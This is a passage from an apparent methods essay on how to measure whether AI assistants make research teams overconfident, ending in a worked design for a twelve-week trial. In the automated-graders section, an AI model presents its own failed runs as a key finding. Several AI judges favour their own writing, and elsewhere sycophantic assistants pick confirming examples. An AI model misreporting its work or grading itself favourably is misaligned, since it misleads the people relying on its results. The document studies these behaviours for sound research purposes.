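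Repeating the experiments provides better evidence than any panel, though it may take years. Organisers needn't repeat them all because, as Lehmann explains, checking only a random sample preserves the incentive to forecast honestly, as long as forecasters can't tell in advance which questions will be checked. Organisers could seal the forecasts for 40 conclusions, then pick ten at random to check. If the teams were 90% sure of each conclusion, about nine of the ten should be right. If a perfect check confirmed only six, the teams would almost certainly have been overconfident, because a result that low would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

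Most repeat experiments are less reliable than that. If they confirm a true conclusion 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, well-calibrated teams would see six or fewer conclusions confirmed about 29% of the time, so that result would provide little evidence of overconfidence. Organisers with a small budget may learn more from five thorough repeats than from ten weak ones, although with only five they could detect only a large error.

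### What a computer-checked proof settles

Organisers can use a proof checker to judge answers to some mathematical questions, without a panel or a repeat experiment. This program verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the stated assumptions and earlier steps. Once a proof passes, it doesn't matter how quickly its authors worked or whether an AI wrote it. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's AI took 30 hours to produce a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles first proved in the 1990s.

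Mathematicians who don't yet have a proof can reach a conclusion too early. They might declare a conjecture true because it holds in a million cases, or abandon it after several attempted proofs fail, although a failed proof doesn't show the conjecture is false. A dated forecast can record how sure they were, and a later proof or counterexample can settle whether they were right.

The formal statement also has to match the question. Suppose the robot team has a checked proof that its new controller never lets the arm stray by more than a millimetre. If the statement assumes perfect sensors, the proof is valid but doesn't establish how the real arm will behave. Someone who understands the robot has to notice that assumption. The team could settle too early, as Wang describes, if it stops thinking about the sensors because it has a valid proof about the controller.

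### Automated graders

A study with hundreds of reports might use AI models to grade them, because experts are slow and expensive. But models may favour their own writing over text by people or other models, according to earlier research reviewed in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025).

A grader with this preference could reverse the result of a study. Suppose expert judges would give the control teams' reports an average of 70 and the assisted teams' reports 65. If the assistant wrote much of the assisted reports, and the same model grades both sets of reports but adds eight points for its own writing, the assisted teams' average will rise to 73 and the assistant will appear to have improved research that it made worse.

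Hiding the authors' names isn't enough to prevent this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Every judge favoured its own answers, even those judges whose answers ranked among the worst, and knowing which model had written an answer didn't explain the preference. Names can add a separate bias, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) finds, so organisers should still remove them.

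More capable graders aren't necessarily fairer. Yang, Hu and colleagues' *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found across 20 models that greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes experiments in which models that refined their own text made it more fluent and came to favour it more strongly. A research team that has its assistant rewrite a report repeatedly might therefore get a higher grade without doing any more research.

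The size of the bias varies, however. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models only slightly favoured stories from their own model family or from models trained to have the same character. A model may also give its own answer a high score because that answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that separate bias from real differences in quality by using tasks with verifiable answers. Organisers could do the same by taking conclusions they know to be right or wrong and asking a person and the assistant each to write up the same conclusion and evidence. If the grader scores the assistant's version higher, the extra points reflect the writing rather than the research.

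Choosing a grader from a different company may help, but *Who Judges Matters* also cites evidence that models favour other models that behave like them. Organisers should therefore have experts grade a random sample of reports from assisted and control teams, without knowing which group each report came from. If the experts and the automated grader find the same gap between the two groups, the grader's scores for the remaining reports become more credible.

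Even an unbiased grader can miss a bad conclusion if it adds up points for separate strengths. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with the limit on output length set too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. The model then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The leading models met 65% of Epoch's criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) notes that the models had one attempt at each of 11 tasks and no human help, so a person working with them might have caught the mistake. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, in a later round, none of six models met the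 standard Epoch expects of its employees.

AI reviewers can still help find problems. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later considered most serious, but listed them alongside many minor ones. One reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others criticised, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. Both final papers were poor, so the stricter reviewers may have been harsh about everything. Organisers should test a grader on good and bad reports before using it, and let a person decide which faults undermine a conclusion.

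### Matching the standard to the question

| Question | Suitable standard | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar questions with answers within weeks | Outcomes and stated confidence | Success may depend on familiar questions |
| A few questions with answers years away | Blinded panel, then repeats of a random sample | Experts may share a mistake |
| A precise mathematical statement | Computer-checked proof | The formal statement may not match the real question |
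| A question that nobody can ever settle | Blinded panel, with reciprocal scoring across groups that use different sources | Agreement may reflect a shared error |
| A question still taking shape | Randomly delayed answers and expert ratings of the questions that result | The value of a new question may take years to appear |

When answers do arrive, organisers can use them to test the two sides' claims. Suppose a panel reviews 200 conclusions before anyone knows the answers, and rates half of them sound and half hasty. The teams were 85% sure of every conclusion. If about 85 of the 100 conclusions rated hasty prove right, the panel has not found overconfidence, and its members should reconsider what they count as haste. They could still object that an easy further test would have prevented some of the 15 errors, but they would have to name the test and show that it was worth running.

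If 86 of the conclusions the panel judged sound prove right, but only 65 of those it judged hasty, even people who trust only outcomes should take the panel's judgments seriously. The panel would have identified the overconfident teams while they still had time to reopen their questions.

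## Whether effects seen in one session grow or fade over weeks

Short experiments avoid many of the problems of long ones. Nobody has to give up AI for two months, the model doesn't change halfway through, and few people drop out. Short experiments could replace long ones if an assistant had the same effect in a team's eighth week as in its first hour. People who want to follow an inquiry over time doubt that the effect stays the same. A team that makes a mistake in week one may catch it in week five, or may by then have built a month of work on it.

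### What one session can show

The fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% comes from one of five experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Three of the other experiments also scored the answers. When no money was at stake, people without AI got 27.5% right and people with AI got 9.2% right. In the one that asked about confidence, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with AI on a 100-point scale.

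The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI model was almost always wrong. With ordinary questions, people may stop saying "I don't know" because the AI gave them a good answer. That can't explain these results, so the experiments show that a plausible answer can make people commit themselves even when it is wrong. The results don't show that the participants were foolish, because nobody had told them how the questions were selected, and someone whose assistant is usually right has some reason to believe it.

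The figures also don't show how much harm an ordinary assistant does. Suppose people took its advice on 90% of questions, the advice was right 90% of the time, and they got 28% of the remaining questions right on their own. They would be right 84% of the time overall, so an average confidence of 76% would be too low. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an assistant that is usually right.

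Small payments changed the result only slightly. In one experiment, people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before every question. "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI, and from 32% to 41% among people without it. A research team has far more to lose from a wrong answer, but the loss may not come for months.

*Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, by Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025), tested a way to keep people searching. Forty students had up to 25 minutes to research how AI affects education, using the AI search tool Perplexity. Half also received questions such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" A researcher watching over Zoom chose when to send each one. Students who received the questions covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with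 2.6 for the others, and 80% followed up an idea with further queries, compared with 50%.

Six of the 20 students without the questions stopped within ten minutes, and four of those six had typed in only the assigned topic. One of the 20 students with the questions stopped that early. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Both groups used AI, so the study can't show that AI made anyone stop early. It also can't show whether the questions would still work in the eighth week. Some students were already ignoring the questions within the 25 minutes because the questions interrupted their thinking.

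The civic evidence study, *EJAI*, found that people settled on conclusions early both with and without AI. In its first stage, five people judged a proposed data centre using a map and documents, and five others had an AI assistant as well. One person with the assistant reported consulting the documents "a lot less". One without it guessed that data centres might lower unemployment because "they hire a lot of people nearby". The assistant is therefore not always the cause of an early conclusion in week one, so a study also needs to track how such guesses change over time in teams without AI.

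In the second stage, 15 people spent eight minutes with each of three tools. When people used a single assistant, the researchers counted 12 instances of checking a claim and 13 of relying on one without checking. When people used a tool that pointed out missing evidence and had two AI characters argue, the researchers counted 21 instances of checking and 5 of relying without checking. This tool may have encouraged checking, but people may also look harder at a tool that is new to them, and that effect would wear off.

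### How a small mistake could grow

A team's overconfidence can grow over weeks even if nobody's psychology changes. Celik and Al-Hashimi worried that a researcher would treat an assistant's answer as established in the next prompt. If a conclusion rests on five such answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 59%. A team that feels 95% sure throughout is overconfident by 5 percentage points after the first answer and by 36 after the fifth.

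An assistant can also supply evidence that seems to support a guess but doesn't. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, people stated their guess and how likely it was to be right, and the AI model then gave them another example. Of the people who used default GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those given examples from a list of random even numbers. Confidence rose by 5 points in the first group and fell by 57 in the second.

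Batista and Griffiths attribute this to how the assistant chooses its examples. Suppose the robot team thinks there is a 60% chance that the slow controller is the cause, and a maintenance log picked at random fits this theory 80% of the time if the theory is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Each random log that fits should double the odds, so three in a row should raise the team's confidence to 92%. But if the assistant searches two years of logs for three that fit, it will find them whatever the cause, so the team should stay at 60%. A team that doesn't know how the assistant picked the logs will still go to 92%, even though its reasoning is sound.

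Batista and Griffiths prove that when many people reason this way, each grows more confident in their own theory, but the share who favour each theory doesn't change on average. In principle, confidence should keep rising with more examples. But the typical participant finished in about five minutes, and a rise of five points over three rounds doesn't show how far confidence would rise over eight weeks of real work, where some evidence comes from machines and colleagues.

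Personalised memory could make an assistant more agreeable over weeks. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, about 90 queries each, and compared the personal advice that five AI models gave with and without this material. A short profile of the user made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable advice and Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely, but made no significant difference to GPT 5.1. Newer models have since replaced all five, and the differences among them suggest that developers can prevent the problem. The study measured only the models' answers, so it does not show whether users would have become more confident.

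Teammates who share an assistant may mistake its consistent answers for agreement among themselves. In *EJAI*, one participant took agreement between the two AI characters as a sign that a claim was credible, although both ran on the same model and drew on the same evidence. Longer projects give teams more chances to count the same answer as several independent ones.

Effort already spent could also make a team reluctant to reopen a question. An engineer who has spent six weeks refining the new controller has a reason to dismiss a bad test result. Yet some of this reluctance may be sensible. A test that finds the true cause in week seven leaves only one week to use the answer, compared with six in week two, so it is worth less. If teams reopen fewer questions late in a project, that doesn't by itself show that they have become more stubborn.

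### What could make it fade

People can learn quickly that an assistant is unreliable if someone tells them when it was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI model, for up to five minutes each. The model always argued for the right answer with some people and always for the wrong one with others.

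| | Followed the reliable model | Followed the unreliable model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Never learned the right answers | 38% | 48% |

People could tell a good adviser from a bad one after a few conversations, but only if they got feedback. *Learning to Trust* (2026) found that people who got immediate feedback could even learn to interpret an AI model whose answers were less accurate the more confident it claimed to be.

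Research teams rarely get feedback that fast. Suppose 30% of an assistant's claims are wrong. Over eight weeks, a team that tests one claim a week has a 6% chance of seeing no mistakes, while a team that tests one every four weeks has a 49% chance. If both of the second team's tests come out well, it has some reason to trust the assistant more. The same assistant could therefore make a software team more careful and a team waiting on slow laboratory results less careful. A team also learns nothing about the assistant from a failed experiment if it blames the equipment.

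Colleagues' objections may partly take the place of feedback, especially when a person has to defend a result to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs, appear to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. But colleagues can object only to what they see, and people often consult an assistant alone.

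A review date may force a team to look again at its evidence, but the time pressure may also make the team less careful. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said that when they were short of time, they cared more about finishing than about understanding how the AI had produced its output. One said, "When I am rushing, I am more mindless." The teams in Microsoft's 100-minute research sprint said much the same. A deadline probably helps only if someone outside the team has time to read the work before it is due.

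An effect can also fade because people get better at the task. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), fact-checkers' unaided accuracy rose from 75% to 83% between waves of testing, and AI assistance no longer made them more accurate.

### Studies that lasted for weeks

*Out of sync* provides the best evidence that a single session can mislead. In the study, 17 student teams (48 students in the analysis) met weekly to solve problems with an AI teammate that decided when to speak. In nine teams, the AI questioned ideas when the group agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions. After each session, students rated how well their team had combined ideas, built on them and dealt with disagreements.

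Teams with the encouraging teammate rated their collaboration lower than teams with the questioning one in the first session, but higher by the last session analysed. A study of the first session alone would therefore have ranked the two teammates in the opposite order on this measure. Students still found the encouraging teammate less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". The researchers suggest that these teams may have grown closer by putting up with it.

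After the first session, the researchers also loosened the software's restrictions on both teammates and changed how the teammates decided when to speak. Both kinds of team got the revision at the same time, but it could have helped one kind more, so part of the reversal may be due to the revision rather than experience. The analysis covered only four sessions, each with about ten minutes of chat, and no team worked without AI. Nobody measured whether a team had reached its conclusions too early. The teammate that questioned quick agreement would be an obvious one to use in a study that measured this.

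Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for a month. In weeks zero, two and four, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points while people were using it. Accuracy on the new items they judged alone was 15.3 points lower in week four than in week zero. Accuracy at the start of a session fell by only 6.8 points, which could be chance.

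Most of the decline therefore seems to have appeared during a session and worn off before the next one. The study had no group without AI, so boredom with a third 40-minute session could explain the decline just as well as dependence on the chatbot could. Research teams could still use the same order of testing, with members recording their confidence before and after using the assistant each Monday. Organisers could then see whether any rise during one session is still there a week later.

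The longest record of people checking AI work suggests that the effects grow over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source software, over seven months in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, approvals of changes written by people fell from 38% in January to 29% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

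Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-earned trust, because reviewers who were merely becoming more trusting would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But developers updated the agents during 2025, and better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. The researchers didn't directly measure code quality and acknowledge that they can't rule out improvement. Planting errors in the code could test whether reviewers had become less careful. For example, they would have become less careful if they caught 60% of the errors in their first month and 40% in their seventh, but if they still caught 60%, the extra approvals were probably deserved.

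Fewer approvals of single steps needn't mean less oversight. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked wrong. They may have moved from approving everything to watching for trouble. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the rate of interruptions stayed stable over time, and users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts.

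In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026), 114 people rated their own dependence on AI higher after more than a year, while their attitudes to it, both positive and negative, weakened. A weekly question about how much people like or fear their assistant would not have detected the growing dependence. For *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed a university campus three times in six months, and daily AI use rose from 52% to 96%. On the most complex problems, people's belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. But each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, some of whom left or joined between rounds, so the study can't show whether anyone's overconfidence grew.

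### Narrower fields and early conclusions

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication, analyzed 41.3 million papers and might seem to show the long-term result of the effects seen in single sessions. It found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't and receive 4.8 times as many citations. As a group, though, they cover a narrower range of topics and move towards areas with plenty of data.

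That evidence is about whole fields. Suppose ten robotics laboratories all switch to studying faults that leave long maintenance logs, because AI handles logs well. The field would narrow, but each laboratory might still test every possible cause before naming one. Ten laboratories could also study ten different faults and each accept its assistant's first suggestion. Published papers don't record when their authors became sure or which alternatives they dropped. The data also span several eras of AI, including methods much older than today's assistants, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in ambition and funding.

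It is unclear whether AI makes individual papers less original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that research using AI scored higher on measures of novelty, though this depended on how the researchers used it. Papers could still be crowding into the same few areas, even if each one combines ideas in a new way.

### What weekly data would show

To tell whether an effect grows or fades, organisers need to take the same measure every week from teams with and without an assistant. They could use overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of answers that later prove right. The table gives hypothetical figures, in percentage points.

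| Pattern | Assisted, week 1 | Assisted, week 8 | Control, week 1 | Control, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effect grows | 10 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| The effect fades | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The effect lasts | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| The control teams catch up | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |

The gap between the groups closes in both the second and the last row. In the second row, it closes because the assisted teams have learned to be careful. In the last row, the control teams have become as overconfident as the assisted teams still are, perhaps because they too have put weeks of effort into an answer. Organisers who report only the gap would say the effect faded in both cases.

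The rate at which teams reach conclusions can be misleading in another way. Suppose a study has 100 teams with an assistant and 100 without, and half the teams in each group are hasty and half are patient. Without an assistant, 30% of the hasty teams and 5% of the patient teams that are still working reach a conclusion each week. The assistant doubles both rates throughout the study.

| Week | Control teams concluding | Assisted teams concluding | Ratio |
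|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5% | 35.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 15.6% | 25.4% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 13.8% | 18.2% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 12.1% | 14.0% | 1.2 |

The effect hasn't changed for any team, but it seems almost to vanish within a month because the hasty teams with an assistant have already finished. By week four, the comparison is mostly between patient teams with an assistant and a mix of hasty and patient teams without one. Organisers can avoid this by asking every team each week how confident it is, including teams that have declared a conclusion.

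A change over time is also harder to detect than a difference in a single week. If a team's random errors in weeks one and eight are unrelated, a study needs twice as many teams to detect a ten-point change in the difference as to detect a ten-point difference in a single week.

Averages can also hide opposite changes. Among Yu and colleagues' reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% less so. If half the research teams in a study grew more overconfident and the other half grew more cautious, the average would stay flat and the original effect would seem to have lasted. If organisers also recorded each time a team caught its assistant in a mistake, they could check whether the teams that caught mistakes were the ones that became more careful. If teams that never caught a mistake became more careful just as fast, something other than learning about the assistant must be responsible.

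## A worked design for a twelve-week study

The design below illustrates how one study can combine scored forecasts, registered plans, embargoed answers, process records and random assignment. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are planning assumptions unless they come from a named source.

### Teams, questions and assistants

Each team has three people, who work ten hours a week for twelve weeks on four research questions. Two of the questions have embargoed answers. The other two are open, so the organisers break each into checkable statements and name one in advance as the main statement. For the robot arm, the main statement might be that replacing the controller removes at least half of the path error.

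Having four questions gives a team a reason to stop working on any one of them. A team with one question and twelve paid weeks would lose nothing by running another test. In this design, the team has an average of 90 person-hours per question, and every extra hour on the arm leaves less time for the other three.

All the assisted teams use the same AI model. Half get a standard assistant, and the other half get a challenging one with extra standing instructions to ask for rival explanations and look for contrary evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tried suitable wording on AI agents working alone. One instruction was to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis", and another was to read at least one source in favour of each candidate answer the agent had seen.

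An AI assistant may make a better devil's advocate than a colleague. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people assigned that role struggled to argue for views they didn't hold. It also cites an experiment in which an AI in the role improved groups' risk predictions under certain conditions.

The organisers should check beforehand that the extra instructions change the assistant's answers. They can borrow another procedure from *Cognitive Bias Signatures*, which asked an agent the same question with no suggested answer, with a wrong one and with the right one. If both versions of the assistant accept the wrong suggestion equally often, the study would be comparing two nearly identical assistants.

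Before assigning teams to groups at random, the organisers ask each team whether it would work without AI for twelve weeks. They include a no-AI group only if at least 228 teams agree, which is enough for three groups of 76, the size worked out below. Teams that decline can still be randomly assigned to one of the two assistants in a separate draw.

| Comparison | What it can show | What it can't show |
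|---|---|---|
| Standard or challenging assistant | Whether asking for alternatives and contrary evidence reduces overconfidence | Whether assistants in general cause overconfidence |
| Standard assistant or no AI, among teams that accepted either | Whether this assistant makes such teams more overconfident | Its effect on teams that refuse to work without AI |
| Embargoed or open questions | Whether overconfidence appears on both kinds | Why it differs, since the questions differ in other ways too |
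| Before or after new evidence in week eight | Whether the groups respond differently to the same evidence | How far either group would have changed its mind without it |

The challenging assistant also slows people down, and the pause alone might help, regardless of what the assistant asks. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI model weakens belief in conspiracy theories. It dealt with a similar problem by having its control group talk to an AI in the same format about an unrelated topic, such as cats versus dogs. The standard assistant could likewise ask as many questions as the challenging one, but about units and file formats.

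The organisers can copy the method of random assignment used in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. An independent statistician assigned the participants using numbers that a public random-number service generated at times registered in advance, so nobody could keep redrawing to get a convenient result.

### Keeping the assistant the same

Freezing the assistant means choosing a dated version of a model and using it throughout. *Just the Facts* ran all three of its conditions on the version of GPT-5.2 dated 11 December 2025. This is easy in a single-sitting experiment, but a provider can retire the model before a twelve-week study ends.

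A model can be retired during a twelve-week study, since Anthropic gives as little as 60 days' notice for public models, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 30 September 2026 it announced that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, so a study that began using that model on 28 September would have lost it after nine weeks. Organisers can avoid this by choosing a model that won't retire before the study ends. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which for Claude Opus 5.5 is 22 September 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised versions, barring safety or compliance concerns, but may retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice.

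Fixing the model doesn't guarantee that the assistant stays the same. Paskov and colleagues point out that providers can also change the system prompt, safety filters and tools around a model, often without saying so. The organisers should therefore build their own interface and save every instruction and tool setting. They should also put the same fifty test questions to both assistants each week, so that they at least know when any sudden shift in the answers happened.

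A frozen version of the assistant is better for this study because the organisers want to know whether a team's behaviour changes between week one and week twelve, though the version may be out of date when the results appear. Hong and colleagues instead added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial. This was more realistic because participants always had current models, but the result applies to a changing set of assistants.

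### The calendar

| Week | What the teams do | What the organisers do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Register a plan and stopping rule for each question, and make their first forecasts | Seal the embargoed answers, then draw lots for the assistants |
| 1–7 | Investigate, forecast every Friday and declare conclusions when ready | Keep the chats, version histories and test logs |
| 8 | Read one new piece of evidence on each question | Release it to every team on Monday morning |
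| 9–11 | Keep forecasting, and reopen questions if they wish | Keep the same records |
| 12 | Make final forecasts on all four questions | Open the embargoed answers after the last forecast |
| 13–52 | Nothing | Run the tests that settle the open statements |

Every team forecasts on all four questions every week, whether or not it has declared a conclusion. Members answer privately with the assistant closed, and the median counts as the team's forecast. They also say whether they think each question is still open. The weekly forms may make everyone more careful than usual.

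The study can allow a year to settle the open questions because the teams don't take part in that work. People are hard to bring back for a later phase. In *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021), about a quarter of the 1,820 psychologists who completed the first phase didn't accept the invitation to a second phase a year or more later.

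### The main outcome

The main outcome is how overconfident teams are when they declare a conclusion. For a whole group, this is the average confidence that teams stated on the day they concluded, minus the share of their answers that prove right. For a single question, the organisers need a yes-or-no measure, so they can call a conclusion badly overconfident if the team gave its answer at least an 80% chance of being right and it was wrong.

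Even perfectly calibrated teams would reach a few conclusions like this, but a rate of 30% or 45% is far higher than chance alone would produce.

Some teams won't reach a conclusion, so their confidence on the day they concluded is undefined. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they measure quality of life in a trial where some patients die. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* distinguishes these undefined outcomes from missing ones, which exist but weren't observed. In the twelve-week study, the correctness of an answer is missing if the answer is still waiting for its bench test.

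Leaving out the questions that teams didn't finish can make a helpful assistant look harmful. Suppose teams work on 100 questions with each assistant, and hasty teams take half of them and careful teams the other half. With the standard assistant, every team concludes, and 20 of the hasty teams' conclusions and 10 of the careful teams' are badly overconfident. The challenging assistant has no effect on the hasty teams, but it leads the careful ones to leave half their questions open, which also halves their bad conclusions to five. The share of questions with a bad conclusion then rises from 30% to 33% (25 of 75) among finished questions, but falls from 30% to 25% among all questions.

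Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that this kind of error can go in any direction and be of any size. In 35 of the 75 experimental articles they reviewed from three leading political science journals, researchers had dropped cases or adjusted their results using a variable the treatment could have affected.

The solution is to give every question a result. *The estimands framework*, a guide to defining exactly what a trial is meant to estimate, describes one way to do this, called a composite strategy, which makes an event such as a death part of the outcome. In this study, a question that a team leaves open counts as having no badly overconfident conclusion.

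The count could still miss a team that is 95% sure of a wrong answer but never declares it. To catch this, every team has to state a probability for each question in weeks seven and twelve. The organisers can then compare confidence with accuracy across all the questions, finished or not. The week-seven comparison is easier to interpret because nobody has seen the new evidence yet.

Neither measure detects a well-calibrated team that stops too soon. To find such teams, the organisers count the planned tests each team had not run when it reached its conclusion, and ask outside experts which of those tests were worth running.

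### The evidence released in week eight

The new evidence should change a careful team's forecast without settling the question. For an embargoed question, the organisers can release one result from the sealed study. For an open question, they can run a test in week seven and release the result, whatever it is. Before the study starts, they should choose the embargoed results so that about half support the answer most people would guess. Otherwise teams may learn to expect evidence against that answer.

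McDiarmid's study shows one way to judge the response. Psychologists read about published findings and gave the probability that each effect was more than trivial. After large repeat studies came out, they read the results and gave new probabilities. McDiarmid compared the new probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner who started from the same beliefs and trusted the repeat study.

In one worked example, a psychologist's best guess for an effect is 0.25 standard deviations, and she is 85% sure that it exceeds 0.1. A repeat study then finds an effect of 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. If she combines her guess with the new result, giving more weight to the more precise of the two, her confidence that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall from 85% to 27%. The 1,096 psychologists in the analysis revised their beliefs substantially in the right direction, but by less than this method implies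 they should have.

A small change in confidence can be the right response to new evidence. Suppose the new result is four times as likely if the slow controller isn't the cause as if it is. A team that was 80% sure of the controller should drop to 50%, but a team that was 95% sure should drop only to 83%. The second team may not have had good reason to be 95% sure, so the organisers should report the response to the new evidence alongside overconfidence in week seven.

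The organisers can also ask teams in week seven how much they would change their view if a given test came out one way or the other, then compare the answers with what the teams do. Asking the question might itself make people more willing to change their minds, so the organisers should ask only a randomly chosen group, as McDiarmid did.

Comparing how often teams reopen a question when new evidence contradicts their answer could be misleading, because the assistant may have affected which teams hold that answer. Coppock (2019) describes the same problem in an experiment that sent emails to election officials. The officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with apparently white, non-Latino names and 64.8% of those from people with Latino names. The researchers also compared how friendly the replies were, which left out the officials who didn't reply. If the least friendly officials ignored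 emails from people with Latino names, the remaining replies would make officials seem friendlier to Latinos than they were overall.

The safer measure again uses every question. In weeks seven and twelve, the organisers count the questions on which a team is at least 80% sure of a wrong answer. They then compare the change in that count between the two groups.

### How many teams the study needs

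Suppose 30% of conclusions are badly overconfident with the challenging assistant and 45% with the standard one. The organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5% level. In Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, the number of conclusions needed in each group is

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

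The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The two rates are p₁ and p₂, n is the number of questions per team, and ρ is the correlation between conclusions from the same team. Without the last bracket, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4575 / 0.0225, or about 160 independent conclusions per group.

Conclusions from one team aren't independent, because a hasty team will tend to be hasty on all four questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the last bracket is 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, so four conclusions from one team give about as much information as two from separate teams. Each group then needs about 303 conclusions, which means 76 teams.

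Nobody has measured this correlation for research teams, and it makes a large difference.

| Correlation within a team | Multiplier | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 52 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

Extra questions are a poor substitute for extra teams. With eight questions each instead of four, the study would still need 62 teams per group at a correlation of 0.3. A better option is to measure how overconfident people are before they start. Rutterford and colleagues note that adjusting for a baseline measurement of the outcome is arguably the strongest way to reduce the correlation. If an hour-long calibration quiz in week zero reduced the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2, 64 teams per group would be enough with four questions each.

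The figure of 76 teams leaves out another source of correlation. The study needs 304 questions' worth of work in each group, but the organisers won't find 304 separate questions. They might find 38 with embargoed answers and 38 open ones, and give each to four teams in each group. Because both groups get the same questions, a hard one affects them equally. But if the standard assistant makes a persuasive mistake about the gearbox, it may mislead all four standard teams working on that question. A correlation of 0.1 from such shared mistakes would raise the multiplier to 2.2 and the number of teams to 88.

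Some teams will also leave. In the eight-week laboratory trial, 25 of 153 people quit or missed too many sessions. To end up with 76 teams per group after losing 15%, the organisers would have to recruit 90. They should still ask for final forecasts from the teams that leave.

### Person-hours and a smaller pilot

A team of three working ten hours a week each would work 360 hours over twelve weeks. Two groups of 76 teams each would require 456 people and about 54,700 hours, before allowing for dropouts. By comparison, participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or about 22,600 hours across all participants. At the two hourly rates METR paid its developers, $50 and $150, wages would total $2.7 million or $8.2 million. Adding a no-AI group of the same size would increase wages by half.

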